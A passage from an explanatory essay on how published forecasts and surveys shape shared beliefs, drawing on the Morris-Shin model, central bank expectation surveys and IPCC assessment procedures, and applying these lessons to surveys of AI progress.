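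But she also has to guess what the others will plan for. Suppose they all put weight w on the public signal and 1 − w on their private ones. In a large group the private errors cancel out, so the average plan is wy + (1 − w)θ. Substituting this into her rule gives her own weight on her private signal, and if she behaves like everyone else, that weight must also equal 1 − w:

1 − w = β(1 − rw)/(α + β), so w = α/(α + β(1 − r)).

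With α = 1, β = 3 and r = 0.5, the weight on the public signal is 0.40, compared with 0.25 if only accuracy mattered. Suppose the published doubling time is four months and her own evidence suggests eight. Her best estimate is seven months, but she plans for 6.4. She expects the others' average estimate to be 6.25 months, and she expects them, on average, to guess that everyone else's average estimate is about 5.7. Each further round of guessing about others' guesses brings the figure closer to four, because the published number is the only evidence they all share.

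This overreaction has a cost. The average squared distance from the truth is

[α + β(1 − r)²]/[α + β(1 − r)]²,

which comes to 0.28 in the example. It would be 0.25 if everyone weighted the evidence for accuracy alone. Without any public signal it would be 0.33, so here the published figure helps even though people lean on it too much.

Making the public signal more precise does harm when α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). This can't happen at r = 0.5, where the expression is zero. With r = 0.75 and β = 16, the average squared error is 0.0625 if there is no public signal. An imprecise public signal, with α = 2, raises the error to 0.083, because people follow it for the sake of agreement and neglect their much better private evidence. Increasing α further lowers the error, which returns to 0.0625 at α = 8 and falls to 0.0425 at α = 16, where public and private information are equally precise.

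Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the result supports openness by central banks, though many readers had taken it as an argument against openness. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of 1/8, at r = 0.75, so improving a public signal can do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the signal. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any private firm.

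In a reply with the same title, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but pointed to the choice between publishing and staying silent. A public signal is better than none only if α/β is above 2r − 1. This threshold is 0.5 at r = 0.75 and approaches 1 as the pull towards agreement grows. Svensson had already observed that some public information always exists. People can already read about AI, and a new survey adds to that information, so Svensson's lower threshold fits it better.

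A factor of eight in precision means typical errors only about 2.8 times smaller, because precision depends on the square of the error. A company that has tested its own unreleased models might well know their abilities that much more exactly than a panel of outsiders, but a regulator with no access to the models probably doesn't. A public forecast of AI progress is therefore more likely to crowd out better knowledge among developers than among regulators.

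Later work gives reasons both for and against disclosure. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) lets the central bank act on the economy as well as talk about it, and finds a considerably stronger case against disclosure. In favor of disclosure, the original model gives agreement no value to the group, whereas all the benefit in the game with two regulators comes from acting together. Svensson cites models in which firms' investments reinforce each other and more public information raises welfare. But *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows that the pull to act together still has a drawback, because it makes people respond more strongly to public information, so the group's behavior as a whole fluctuates more.

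### How shared beliefs about AI could do damage

**Shared error.** Private errors tend to cancel out in a large group, but an error in a public statistic remains however many people use it. Suppose 100 regulators have the precisions in the first example and want their average plan to be as close as possible to the truth. The best weight on the public signal would then be 1/(1 + 100 × 3), or about 0.3%, but they put 40% on it. Morris and Shin give examples from official statistics. Critics blamed flawed data on British earnings for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998, and Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures was unsettling financial markets.

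The 0.3% figure depends on the private errors being independent, which is doubtful for AI. Much of what regulators, journalists and forecasters privately believe about the speed of AI progress may come from the same few charts. Morris and colleagues give an example in which a publisher can combine two sources, one of which contains the same error as its readers' own information. With one choice of numbers, the combined estimate is twice as precise as the independent source alone, yet publishing it leaves readers further from the truth (an average squared error of 0.39 against 0.35). Svensson considers it more sensible to assume that the shared error is half as large in the publisher's source. Publishing the combined estimate then gives a much lower error, 0.20. Which estimate is better to publish therefore depends on the size of the shared error, which is hard to measure. Still, the example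 is a reason to pay for a rough measurement by a new method even when a more precise measurement already exists.

**Copying.** Suppose a panel's published median for some task length is four hours. New evidence would lead its members, working separately, to answers between six and ten hours, with a median of eight. If each of them moves halfway towards the published figure, the answers run from five to seven and the new median is six. The median has then risen by only half as much as it would have if the members had worked separately. Their disagreement has also halved, which a reader could easily mistake for growing knowledge.

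Scoring rules don't prevent this. A forecaster who thinks the median contains information she lacks is right to move towards it, and her own score will probably improve. But the next median becomes less informative for everyone who reads it. Morris and Shin add that people have less reason to gather their own evidence once they expect to rely on the public figure. Morris and colleagues write that the more a central bank has shaped market beliefs, the more it sees "merely its own reflection" when it looks to markets for guidance. The theory doesn't predict how strongly people forecasting AI progress copy each other, so that has to be measured. Organisers can reduce the problem by collecting each person's estimate, with the evidence behind it, before showing the group's.

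**False consensus** occurs when people overestimate how many others share their view. Geiger and colleagues mention an Australian study in which climate sceptics overestimated this by a wide margin. A survey can encourage the mistake if readers assume its respondents represent everyone. AI Digest's contest, for example, drew mostly on its own readers. A regulator who moves in the same circles and shares their expectations could feel sure that her counterpart abroad agrees, prepare alone and lose 3. Reporting results for several groups side by side, as LEAP does, makes this mistake harder to make.

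Two developers deciding whether to delay a release for safety tests can face the same payoffs as the two waiting regulators. Delaying pays 2 if the rival also delays and −3 if the rival goes ahead, while going ahead pays 0. Suppose each is 70% sure that the other will delay, so both do. Then a widely read report shows that AI is advancing faster than expected. Each developer knows that the other has seen it and suspects that the other will now hurry. If their confidence drops to 50%, both go ahead, although neither wanted this outcome or learned anything about its own model. States that fear falling behind each other could reason the same way.

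This argument shows that a report could start a race, but not how often one would. Developers also watch each other's products closely, so anyone measuring the effect on their behaviour would have to separate the influence of a published forecast from that of a rival's latest release. Developers would still fear each other if the forecast were kept secret, because each would have to guess how fast the other was moving and might guess too high. A report could also show that a rival is further behind than people had assumed. Each developer in the example needs a reason to believe that the other will wait, and a report that covered only capabilities would not provide one. If the report also recorded which companies had committed to a delay and which had kept to it, publishing it could bring the developers' confidence back above 60%.

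## What central banks learn from surveys of expectations

Central banks care about shared expectations because people who expect high inflation help to cause it. Firms raise their prices when they expect suppliers and competitors to raise theirs, and workers ask for pay rises that will cover the price increases they expect. In its simplest form,

inflation = expected inflation + pressure from demand + shock.

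Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and a jump in energy prices adds 3 points for one year, bringing inflation to 5%. If people still expect 2% for the following year, inflation falls back to 2% once energy prices stop rising. If they now expect 5%, inflation stays at 5% after the shock has passed, and the central bank has to raise interest rates until weaker demand brings it down.

A bank with an inflation target therefore wants to know whether people believe it will meet the target. Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues write in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, a history of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, that inflation is easier to steer back to the target when expectations have stayed there. Publishing the survey's results can also create shared awareness, but between 2019 and 2023 its web pages had fewer than a thousand visitors in the week after each release.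 Most people who hear of the results presumably do so through newspapers, banks or colleagues.

### Asking professional forecasters

The Survey of Professional Forecasters is the oldest quarterly survey of economic forecasts in the United States. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters*, two research associations ran it from 1968 until 1990, when it was taken over by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, a regional bank in the US central banking system. Its panelists forecast for a living, at banks, universities and consultancies. The panel has averaged about 40 people since 1990, according to the review *Surveys of Professionals*.

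The Philadelphia Fed sends out the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), so all the panelists have the same official figures to work from. They have about ten days to reply, and the results come out about three days after the deadline, according to the bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) lists each new median next to the one from three months before. The 32 forecasters expected unemployment of 4.2% that quarter, down from 4.5% in the previous round. They also gave density forecasts, dividing 100% among ten or eleven ranges for unemployment, inflation and growth. Their average probability that the economy would shrink that quarter fell from 25.1% to 13.3%.

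The Philadelphia Fed thanks most of its survey panelists by name but never reveals who made which forecast. It publishes each forecast under an ID number, so researchers can follow one person's answers for years without knowing whose they are. The numbers are less reliable for the survey's early decades. In *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers*, the bank warns that the earlier organisers may have given the same number to different people.

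The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, started its survey in January 1999. It asks forecasters every January, April, July and October about inflation, growth and unemployment. On average, 58 of about 75 active panel members have replied. Allayioti and colleagues estimate that without new recruits the number of replies would have dropped to around 40. Some members left because their employers had joined forecasting networks and no longer made independent forecasts.

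The ECB asks forecasters about both calendar years and rolling horizons, which are set a fixed time after the latest data. In January 2024, it asked for forecasts of inflation in the calendar years 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028, and also in December 2024 and December 2025, one and two years after the latest data. Forecasters grow more certain about a calendar year as it passes because less of it remains. Rolling horizons remove this effect, so the ECB considers them better for tracking uncertainty. Calendar years make it possible to see how far forecasters have revised their views, because they answer about the same year several times.

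A survey published regularly on a known schedule becomes a common point of reference. By 17 November 2026, Chinn's blog post *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026) had plotted the American panel's latest growth forecast alongside those of a newspaper survey, an investment bank and a Federal Reserve model.

### Asking households and traders

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys about 1,300 heads of household every month. Each stays on the panel for up to a year, and similar numbers join and leave each month. This lets the bank track how the same people's expectations change, as its *Short-Term Inflation Expectations Increase Further, Longer-Term Expectations Stable* (2026) explains.

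According to Reuters' *NY Fed September survey finds public expecting more near-term inflation* (2026), households' median forecast for inflation a year ahead rose from 3.6% to 3.9% in September 2026, the highest since May 2023. Their forecast for five years ahead stayed at 3%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026) reported the same figures for October. A central bank would prefer this pattern to a rise in both forecasts, because it suggests that households see current inflation as temporary.

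But the households' answer of 3% is above the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Professional forecasters gave 2.2% for the next ten years, using the same price index as the target. Households don't necessarily distrust the Federal Reserve, because many may not know the target. Economists can test this with experiments that tell some households what it is. The gap shows that a survey of experts is a poor guide to what the public expects.

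Before each of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings, the New York Fed also surveys primary dealers (firms that trade directly with it) and other investors. Its trading desk created this survey in January 2025 by merging two older ones. According to the New York Fed's *FAQs* (2025), the desk tries to make the non-dealer panel reflect the make-up of US financial markets, and it names the firms that respond. The questions cover the economy and the future path of interest rates. The New York Fed's *Survey of Market Expectations* describes the purpose as gathering market intelligence, so this survey is mainly decision support.

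### Whether forecasters believe the target

The average long-term inflation forecast in the ECB's survey stayed between 1.8% and 2.0% from 1999 to 2019, but Allayioti and colleagues found much more movement in the individual answers. In the early years, when the ECB defined price stability as inflation below 2%, the answers clustered at 1.5%, 1.8% and 2.0%. In May 2003 the ECB clarified that it meant "below, but close to, 2%". Over the following decade the answers had a single peak at 2.0%, which about a third of the panel gave.

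After years of low inflation, belief in that figure weakened. Between early 2019 and the autumn of 2021, fewer than a tenth of forecasters answered 2.0%, and the most common answers were 1.6% and 1.7%. The ECB announced a new target of exactly 2% in July 2021, and 2.0% became the most common answer again. However, inflation was rising at the same time, so the announcement may not be the only cause.

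The ECB had also asked forecasters, in 2019 and 2020, what they thought its old target meant. Nearly all took it to be a range, and the median respondent put the range at 1.7% to 2.0%. Everyone who answered considered 1.8% and 1.9% consistent with the target, but some did not accept 1.7% or 2.0%. Two forecasters could therefore both fully trust the bank to meet its target and still expect different inflation. The answers informed the review that led to the new target, so the survey contributed to a policy decision as well as to shared awareness.

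### Why disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty

If everyone on a panel gives a density forecast, one can average the forecasts into a single distribution. Let μᵢ be the mean of forecaster i's distribution and σᵢ² its variance. The variance of the combined distribution is then

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The first term measures the forecasters' own uncertainty and the second measures their disagreement. Suppose Anna thinks inflation is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, and Ben thinks it is equally likely to be 2% or 4%. Each forecast has a variance of 1. Their means are 2% and 3%, which have a variance of 0.25. In the combined distribution, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% are equally likely, and the variance is 1.25, the sum of the two terms.

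Now suppose a war breaks out, and both Anna and Ben think inflation is equally likely to be −1% or 5%. Each forecast has a mean of 2% and a variance of 9. Their disagreement has fallen to zero, but their uncertainty has grown ninefold. Anyone who saw only their central forecasts would think Anna and Ben had become more certain.

Economists often use disagreement among forecasters as a substitute for uncertainty, because many surveys collect only a single number from each forecaster. Allayioti and colleagues warn against this, especially for long-term forecasts, because forecasters who have little idea what will happen can still agree on the inflation target. In the ECB's survey, individual uncertainty makes up about 85% of total uncertainty about long-term inflation. Individual uncertainty rose from about 0.5 percentage points in 1999–2008 to almost 0.7 in 2009–2019 and about 0.8 after that.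 Disagreement averaged only 0.2 points, and dropping the two highest and two lowest answers removes about half of it.

Disagreement and uncertainty can move in opposite directions. In the New York Fed's household survey for April 2026, disagreement among households about inflation five years ahead increased, but the typical household's uncertainty about it decreased.

### How slowly forecasts change

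If a panel as a whole used all the available information, nobody could predict its next surprise from the way it had just revised its forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested this with the regression

outcome − average forecast = c + β × (average forecast now − average forecast last quarter) + error.

Both forecasts must concern the same future period. If β is zero, the latest revision doesn't help predict the surprise. Using several decades of year-ahead inflation forecasts from the American panel, they estimated β at about 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.5. So when the panel raised its average forecast by half a percentage point, inflation tended to come in about 0.6 points above the new forecast.

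One explanation is that only some forecasters update each quarter. Suppose everyone expected 2% last quarter, and news since then justifies a forecast of 3.1%. If 45% of the panel update and the others repeat their old forecast, the average rises only to 2.5%. The revision is 0.5 points and the expected surprise is 0.6 points, which gives a β of 1.2. In general, if a share λ of forecasters keep their old forecasts each quarter, then β = λ/(1 − λ). An estimate of 1.2 implies that λ is about 0.55 and that a typical forecaster updates every six or seven months.

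Another explanation is that all forecasters update every quarter, but only partly, because each has noisy evidence. In that case, a β of 1.2 means that they give new information a weight of about 46%. The regression can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

If forecasters have different evidence, their average can respond too slowly even though each of them uses their own evidence well. A positive β therefore doesn't mean that individual forecasters are too cautious. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran a similar regression on individual forecasts and mostly found negative coefficients, meaning that individuals tended to revise too far. They could do this only because the surveys publish individual answers. For someone reading the published average, a rise often understates how far the outlook has changed.

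### How accurate and well calibrated the surveys have been

For its first two decades, the ECB's panel had almost no average error in its inflation forecasts because misses in opposite directions cancelled out. Inflation then rose far more than the panel expected. The figures below, in percentage points, come from Allayioti and colleagues. A positive average surprise means inflation was higher than forecast, and the average size of a miss ignores its direction.

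| Period | Average surprise, one year ahead | Average size of a miss, one year ahead | Average surprise, two years ahead | Average size of a miss, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| 2009–2019 | −0.16 | 0.69 | −0.35 | 0.89 |
| 2020–2023 | 3.04 | 3.44 | 5.19 | 5.19 |

In the last period, every two-year inflation forecast was too low. The forecasts averaged 1.45%, while inflation averaged 6.65%. The American panel also missed the surge, since early in 2021 it expected inflation of a little over 2% that year and the actual rate was close to 7%.

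From 1999 to 2023, the ECB's panel forecast inflation no better overall than someone who answered 2% in every round. The panel's root mean squared error, a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.81 points one year ahead and 2.01 two years ahead. The means and standard deviations that Allayioti and colleagues report imply that a constant answer of 2% would have scored about 1.8 and 1.9. The panel clearly did better only in the low-inflation years from 2009 to 2019. It did better on growth and unemployment, where other research that Allayioti and colleagues cite found that its one-year probability forecasts beat simple benchmarks.

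The ECB's own staff forecast about as accurately as the panel. The panel's typical error was 0.99 times the staff's one year ahead and 1.08 times two years ahead, although the two groups forecast at slightly different times. Those ratios imply that the groups' precision differed by less than a fifth, far less than the factor of eight needed for a more precise public forecast to do harm in Morris and Shin's model.

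To check calibration, Allayioti and colleagues recorded where each outcome fell in the panel's combined density forecast. If the forecasts were well calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes would fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. But too many outcomes fell near the top from 1999 to 2008, and too many have fallen near either end since then. So forecasters were still too confident even though they had widened their ranges. In a special survey in 2023, most panelists said they based their probabilities mainly on judgement, while models played a larger part in their central forecasts.

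The ECB also asks forecasters what they assume about oil prices, exchange rates, interest rates and labour costs. Errors in these assumptions account for around 80% of the variation in the errors of one-year inflation forecasts since 2010, and oil prices matter most. This suggests that the forecast errors came more from wrong assumptions about what would drive inflation than from a poor understanding of inflation itself. However, the high-inflation years strongly influence the estimate.

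Forecasts can also change quickly after a shock. According to the Philadelphia Fed, in the second quarter of 2026 the American panel raised its forecast for inflation in that quarter from 2.7% to 6.0%. Forecasters do better in calm conditions. Gascon (2025), in *Revisiting Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the Outlook for 2026*, judged in December that professional forecasts for 2025 had been rather accurate so far.

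### Forecasts that assume the bank will react

A central bank that uses a survey to set interest rates runs into a circularity problem. Suppose forecasters can see a coming shock that would push inflation u points above the target, but the bank can't see it. For every point by which their published forecast exceeds the target, the bank raises interest rates enough to lower inflation by k points. Forecasters who understand this will allow for it. If f is the gap between their forecast and the target, then

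f = u − kf, so f = u/(1 + k).

With a 3-point shock, the forecast is 3 points above the target if the bank ignores the survey, 1.5 points above if k is 1, and 0.3 points above if k is 9. The bank would need an infinite k to cancel the shock completely. The forecast would then equal the target whatever the shock was, and the bank would have nothing to react to. Bernanke and Woodford made this argument in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997).

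A bank that knows k is 9 can multiply the gap of 0.3 by ten to recover the shock. But doing so also multiplies any error in the survey by ten, so a 0.1-point error in the average forecast becomes a one-point error in the estimate of the shock.

The real surveys show signs of circularity. When the ECB asked panelists what they use to form their five-year inflation forecasts, they named the ECB's inflation target most often. Their use of other surveys had grown the most since 2018. In the United States, *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* (Jacobs, 2026) found that revisions of inflation forecasts depend more on news about the three-month Treasury bill rate than on news about unemployment. That rate closely follows the Federal Reserve's rate, so forecasters may be taking part of their view of inflation from the Fed, which wants to learn from them.

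The ECB panel's two-year inflation forecasts barely moved in 25 years, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points compared with 1.88 for inflation. The forecasters could have trusted the bank to correct every shock, or they could have had no idea what was coming and fallen back on the target. Their density forecasts help separate these explanations, because someone who trusts the bank should give little probability to inflation far from the target.

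Forecasts are also easier to interpret when the survey asks for the assumptions behind them. A forecast of 2% inflation is reassuring if the forecaster assumes that interest rates will stay where they are, but closer to a warning if the forecaster assumes a steep rise in rates.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Central banks use these surveys in their own decisions as well as to inform the public. The ECB's Governing Council considers each round's results at its interest-rate meeting, and the public gets them on the next working day. The surveys have probably lasted for decades partly because the banks that pay for them also use them, so their survival is weak evidence that anyone would keep paying for an AI survey that only informed the public.

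Inflation is also much easier to measure than AI progress. Statistical agencies publish it every month using an agreed method. When the US government shutdown left a gap in the official data for October 2025, the Philadelphia Fed gave its panelists an estimate for the missing month and let them substitute their own. AI has no comparable official series. METR changes its tasks as models improve, so someone forecasting a time horizon several years ahead has to guess both how capable AI will be and how METR will measure it.

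Nobody sets a target for AI progress, so a survey of AI forecasts can't show whether people trust an institution to meet one. This makes agreement among forecasters easier to interpret, because they can't all have copied an official target, though they may all have copied the same chart. Their forecasts are also less likely to change what they predict, because no authority speeds up or slows down AI research to keep it on a planned path. Forecasts of harm could still have this effect. If a widely read forecast of AI-assisted cyberattacks leads companies to strengthen their defences, the attacks may not happen, and the forecast will look wrong because companies acted on it. An AI survey can use the ECB's remedy of asking forecasters for their assumptions, in this case about regulation, investment and safety measures.

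The timing of the American survey is also worth copying. Its panelists all start from the same GDP figure, so it matters less that the Philadelphia Fed doesn't record when each one replies. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, some panelists may have answered before seeing METR's Mythos result and others after, because it came out shortly before the survey closed. AI developers and testers have no shared release calendar, so organisers can't avoid this problem entirely, but they can keep the response window short and record the date of each answer.

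Quarterly rounds may be too slow for some questions. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by almost 80% between quarterly surveys. Asking about the same future date in frequent rounds would also let researchers test whether AI forecasters update as slowly as the American inflation panel did. Researchers would need many rounds for a reliable answer, since even decades of inflation forecasts left a wide margin of error around β.

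Surveys about AI progress can use density forecasts and anonymous individual data with little change. Anonymity may matter even more for AI than for inflation, because many of the best-informed people work for the companies whose progress they would be forecasting.

The ECB's record also shows that it takes a long time to judge a panel. At the end of 2019, after more than 80 rounds, its panel's one-year inflation forecasts had missed by an average of less than a tenth of a percentage point. That average gave no sign that the panel's two-year forecasts would soon miss by more than five percentage points. LEAP's first wave was in the summer of 2025, so even a good score on its early questions would reveal little about how well its panel would handle a sudden change in the pace of AI progress.

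## What the IPCC shows about agreed assessments, and the AI reports modelled on it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks scientists to agree on what the evidence supports, and then asks governments to agree on the wording of the summary. Central banks, by contrast, publish their survey panelists' forecasts without trying to reconcile them. Two United Nations agencies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 countries now belong to it. Volunteer scientists write its reports, including six full assessments since 1990.

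### How the IPCC makes a report

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate the participants, who draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. De Pryck argues in *Governmental Approval* that governments come to own a report through this whole process, not only by approving it at the end. She bases this partly on her observation of the panel's plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022.

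The IPCC's elected officers choose the authors, mostly from lists that governments and observer organisations supply. Each team should cover the range of scientific views, mix newcomers with people who have worked on earlier reports, and normally include at least two authors from developing countries. The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature. Where scientists disagree, the authors must describe every view with significant scientific support and give the arguments for it.

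Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft for at least eight weeks, and governments later comment on the summary alone. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who may not write or review the chapter they oversee. Once the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, all the comments and the authors' replies.

In the last stage, government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The authors attend, and the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes the session as a dialogue between the two groups. Governments give the underlying chapters a weaker endorsement. They "accept" them as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line, and the cover must carry the words "but not approved in detail". Approval is slow. For the Synthesis Report, which draws a whole assessment together,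 the rules set aside five to seven working days for a summary of 5 to 10 pages and a longer text of 30 to 50.

If the approved summary no longer matches a chapter, the chapter's authors may change the chapter to match. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), these are the only changes they may make after governments have accepted the chapter, apart from minor editorial fixes. They must also list the changes in writing. Although this could look like politics overruling science, the summary must be consistent with the facts in the chapters, and the chapters' authors advise on whether it is.

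Governments can still remove material from the summaries. *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, 2014) discusses a case in Berlin in 2014, when delegates removed figures that showed emissions by countries' income level. The figures stayed in the underlying report, but few people read it. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter on these sessions, the summaries are the IPCC's most widely circulated products, and their sentences appear in ministers' speeches and news coverage.

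The week-long session in which delegations argue over an IPCC report is a public event of the kind Lewis described in his account of common knowledge. Every delegation watches the others agree to the same sentences, so none can reasonably doubt later that the others have seen them. A report by scientists alone would not create this shared awareness, even if it were better written. The awareness is shared only among the delegates in the room, who still have to tell their ministers.

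### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

The IPCC's rules call for summaries that are "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", more familiar as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In practice this leads to conditional statements, which describe what meeting a target would require without telling governments to adopt it. In a 2018 special report, for example, the IPCC found that holding global warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050.

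An oil exporter and a sinking island state can both accept a sentence of that form because it leaves open what either should do. The restriction therefore helps make agreement possible. It also makes IPCC reports closer to shared awareness than to decision support, since they set out consequences for everyone without recommending an option to anyone in particular. For more specific requests, countries that belong to the UN climate treaty can ask the IPCC for a Technical Paper on a topic, which may use only material that is already in the IPCC's reports or that those reports relied on.

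### Calibrated language

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales for describing uncertainty. If hundreds of authors each used their own words instead, readers couldn't tell whether "probably" in one chapter meant the same as "we expect" in another.

The first scale is for confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high, which gives a grid of nine cells. They use the finding's position on the grid to judge their confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Evidence is most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. Authors also have to explain in the chapter how they reached the rating, in a passage called a traceable account.

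The second scale is for likelihood, and it applies when authors can put a probability on an outcome.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence is separate from probability. For example, the statement that a fair coin is "about as likely as not" to land heads deserves very high confidence, because everybody understands coins. The guidance warns authors not to use that likelihood term to mean that nobody knows. Where they don't know enough to give a probability, they should describe the evidence and agreement instead.

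The three highest terms all run up to 100%, and the three lowest all run down to 0%, so everything that is "very likely" is also "likely". A record of these labels can therefore show that authors were overconfident, but not that they were too cautious. Suppose authors call 100 findings "likely". If only 50 turn out to be true, the authors were overconfident. If 95 turn out to be true, they were probably too cautious, but nobody can show that the label was wrong, since 95% lies within the range for "likely".

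Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups of authors tend to converge on a view, become too sure of it, and cling to numbers from earlier reports. They suggest that each author write down an individual estimate before the discussion starts, which is also the remedy for copying in forecasting panels. They also ask authors for information on the tails of a distribution, because unlikely outcomes can matter most if their effects are large or irreversible.

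### What readers make of the words

The likelihood scale works only if people read the words as the IPCC defines them. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Participants read sentences containing the IPCC's terms and estimated the intended probabilities. Their estimates were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions are.

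Errors towards the middle can change decisions at both ends of the scale. The official in the earlier example could spend 20 on preparations to prevent a loss of 100. If a report calls the danger "very unlikely", meaning a chance of at most 10%, her expected loss is at most 10 and she should not prepare. If she takes the phrase to mean 30%, she will spend the 20. A second official, who would have to spend 80 to prevent the same loss, should prepare when the danger is "very likely", because the chance is then at least 90%. If he takes the phrase to mean 70%, he will not prepare.

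Printing the numbers next to the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. It also reported that people in different countries and languages agreed more closely on what the sentences meant. The second result matters more for shared awareness, which depends on readers drawing the same conclusion from the same text. In an earlier experiment, Budescu's team gave some participants the IPCC's table of definitions to consult, but this worked less well than putting the numbers in the sentence.

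Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that, despite the improvement, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions when they had the figures in front of them. They also reported Budescu's suggestion that some participants couldn't keep their own opinions about the climate out of their answers. If he is right, no wording will remove the problem completely.

Budescu (2016) later recommended that the IPCC let authors narrow a range when the data allow it, so that a finding could be "likely (65%–75%)" where the default range for "likely" was 60% to 85%. This would also help later readers check the forecasts, though he was not arguing for that benefit. A range that stops short of both 0% and 100% can be wrong in either direction, so readers could check it for underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

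### How past projections fared

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Four of them came from the first four IPCC assessments. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the warming that followed.

A temperature projection can be wrong because the model responds incorrectly to greenhouse gases or because its makers misjudged future emissions. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by dividing the warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system. Suppose a projection assumed 1.5 extra watts per square metre and predicted 0.9°C of warming, but the actual figures were 1 watt and 0.6°C. The projected warming was 50% too high, but both ratios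 are 0.6°C per watt per square metre, so the model's response was correct and the error was in the assumed emissions. On this comparison, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

Much as in the invented example, a well-known projection that James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988 overestimated warming by about 50% in its middle scenario, largely because it assumed higher emissions of methane and ozone-damaging gases than actually occurred. Similarly, wrong assumptions about things like oil prices accounted for most of the variation in the ECB panel's inflation errors. In both cases, readers could find this out only because the forecasters had written down their assumptions.

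### Whether consensus hides the extremes

Climate models handle global average temperature better than any other quantity. The complaint that the IPCC is too cautious is mostly about other things, above all ice. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the IPCC didn't think the literature allowed it to estimate this. It stated the omission in the summary, but anyone who remembered only the range would have missed it. The top of the range was also lower than the 88 centimetres in the previous assessment, although scientists had since become more worried about the ice.

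*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) used this case to argue that seeking agreement can push aside outcomes that are poorly understood and very damaging. It accepted that agreement had been valuable when governments still needed convincing that people were warming the planet, but argued that exploring the full range of uncertainty had since become more important. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) went further and argued that scientists themselves are biased towards the less dramatic of two defensible statements, because they value restraint and scepticism and expect criticism for sounding alarmist. In support, it cited several effects of warming that IPCC assessments had underestimated.

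The argument is strongest where experts disagree about how likely a disaster is. If four of five authors put the chance of some extreme outcome at 5% and the fifth puts it at 40%, their median is 5% and their average is 12%. A government whose precautions cost a tenth of the possible loss should take them if the chance is 12%, but not if it is 5%. A text that all five can sign will probably reflect the view of the four, so that everyone who relies on it neglects the same danger.

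Defenders of the IPCC can reply that its reports have changed. The 2010 guidance calls for reporting the tails of the distribution, and the Sixth Assessment Report did so for sea level. It gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. That statement went through the same line-by-line approval as the rest. The temperature record also weighs against a general bias, since habitual understatement should have made most of the 17 projections too low, and most were not.

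People also remember underestimates more easily than correct estimates, and nobody has a complete list of IPCC findings with their outcomes. Such a list would be hard to grade because the likelihood terms are open-ended. The charge of underestimation seems justified for the ice sheets in 2007, but unproven as a claim about consensus in general. The sixth assessment shows that governments can agree to print a frightening possibility next to a central range if the authors include it.

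### The years between reports

IPCC assessments now come six to eight years apart, and until recently people quoted old figures for most of that time. Forster, Smith and colleagues (2023) began a yearly series of updates with *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2022*. Each paper uses methods as close as possible to those of the sixth assessment to update a short list of quantities, such as emissions, human-caused warming and the carbon budget, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given level.

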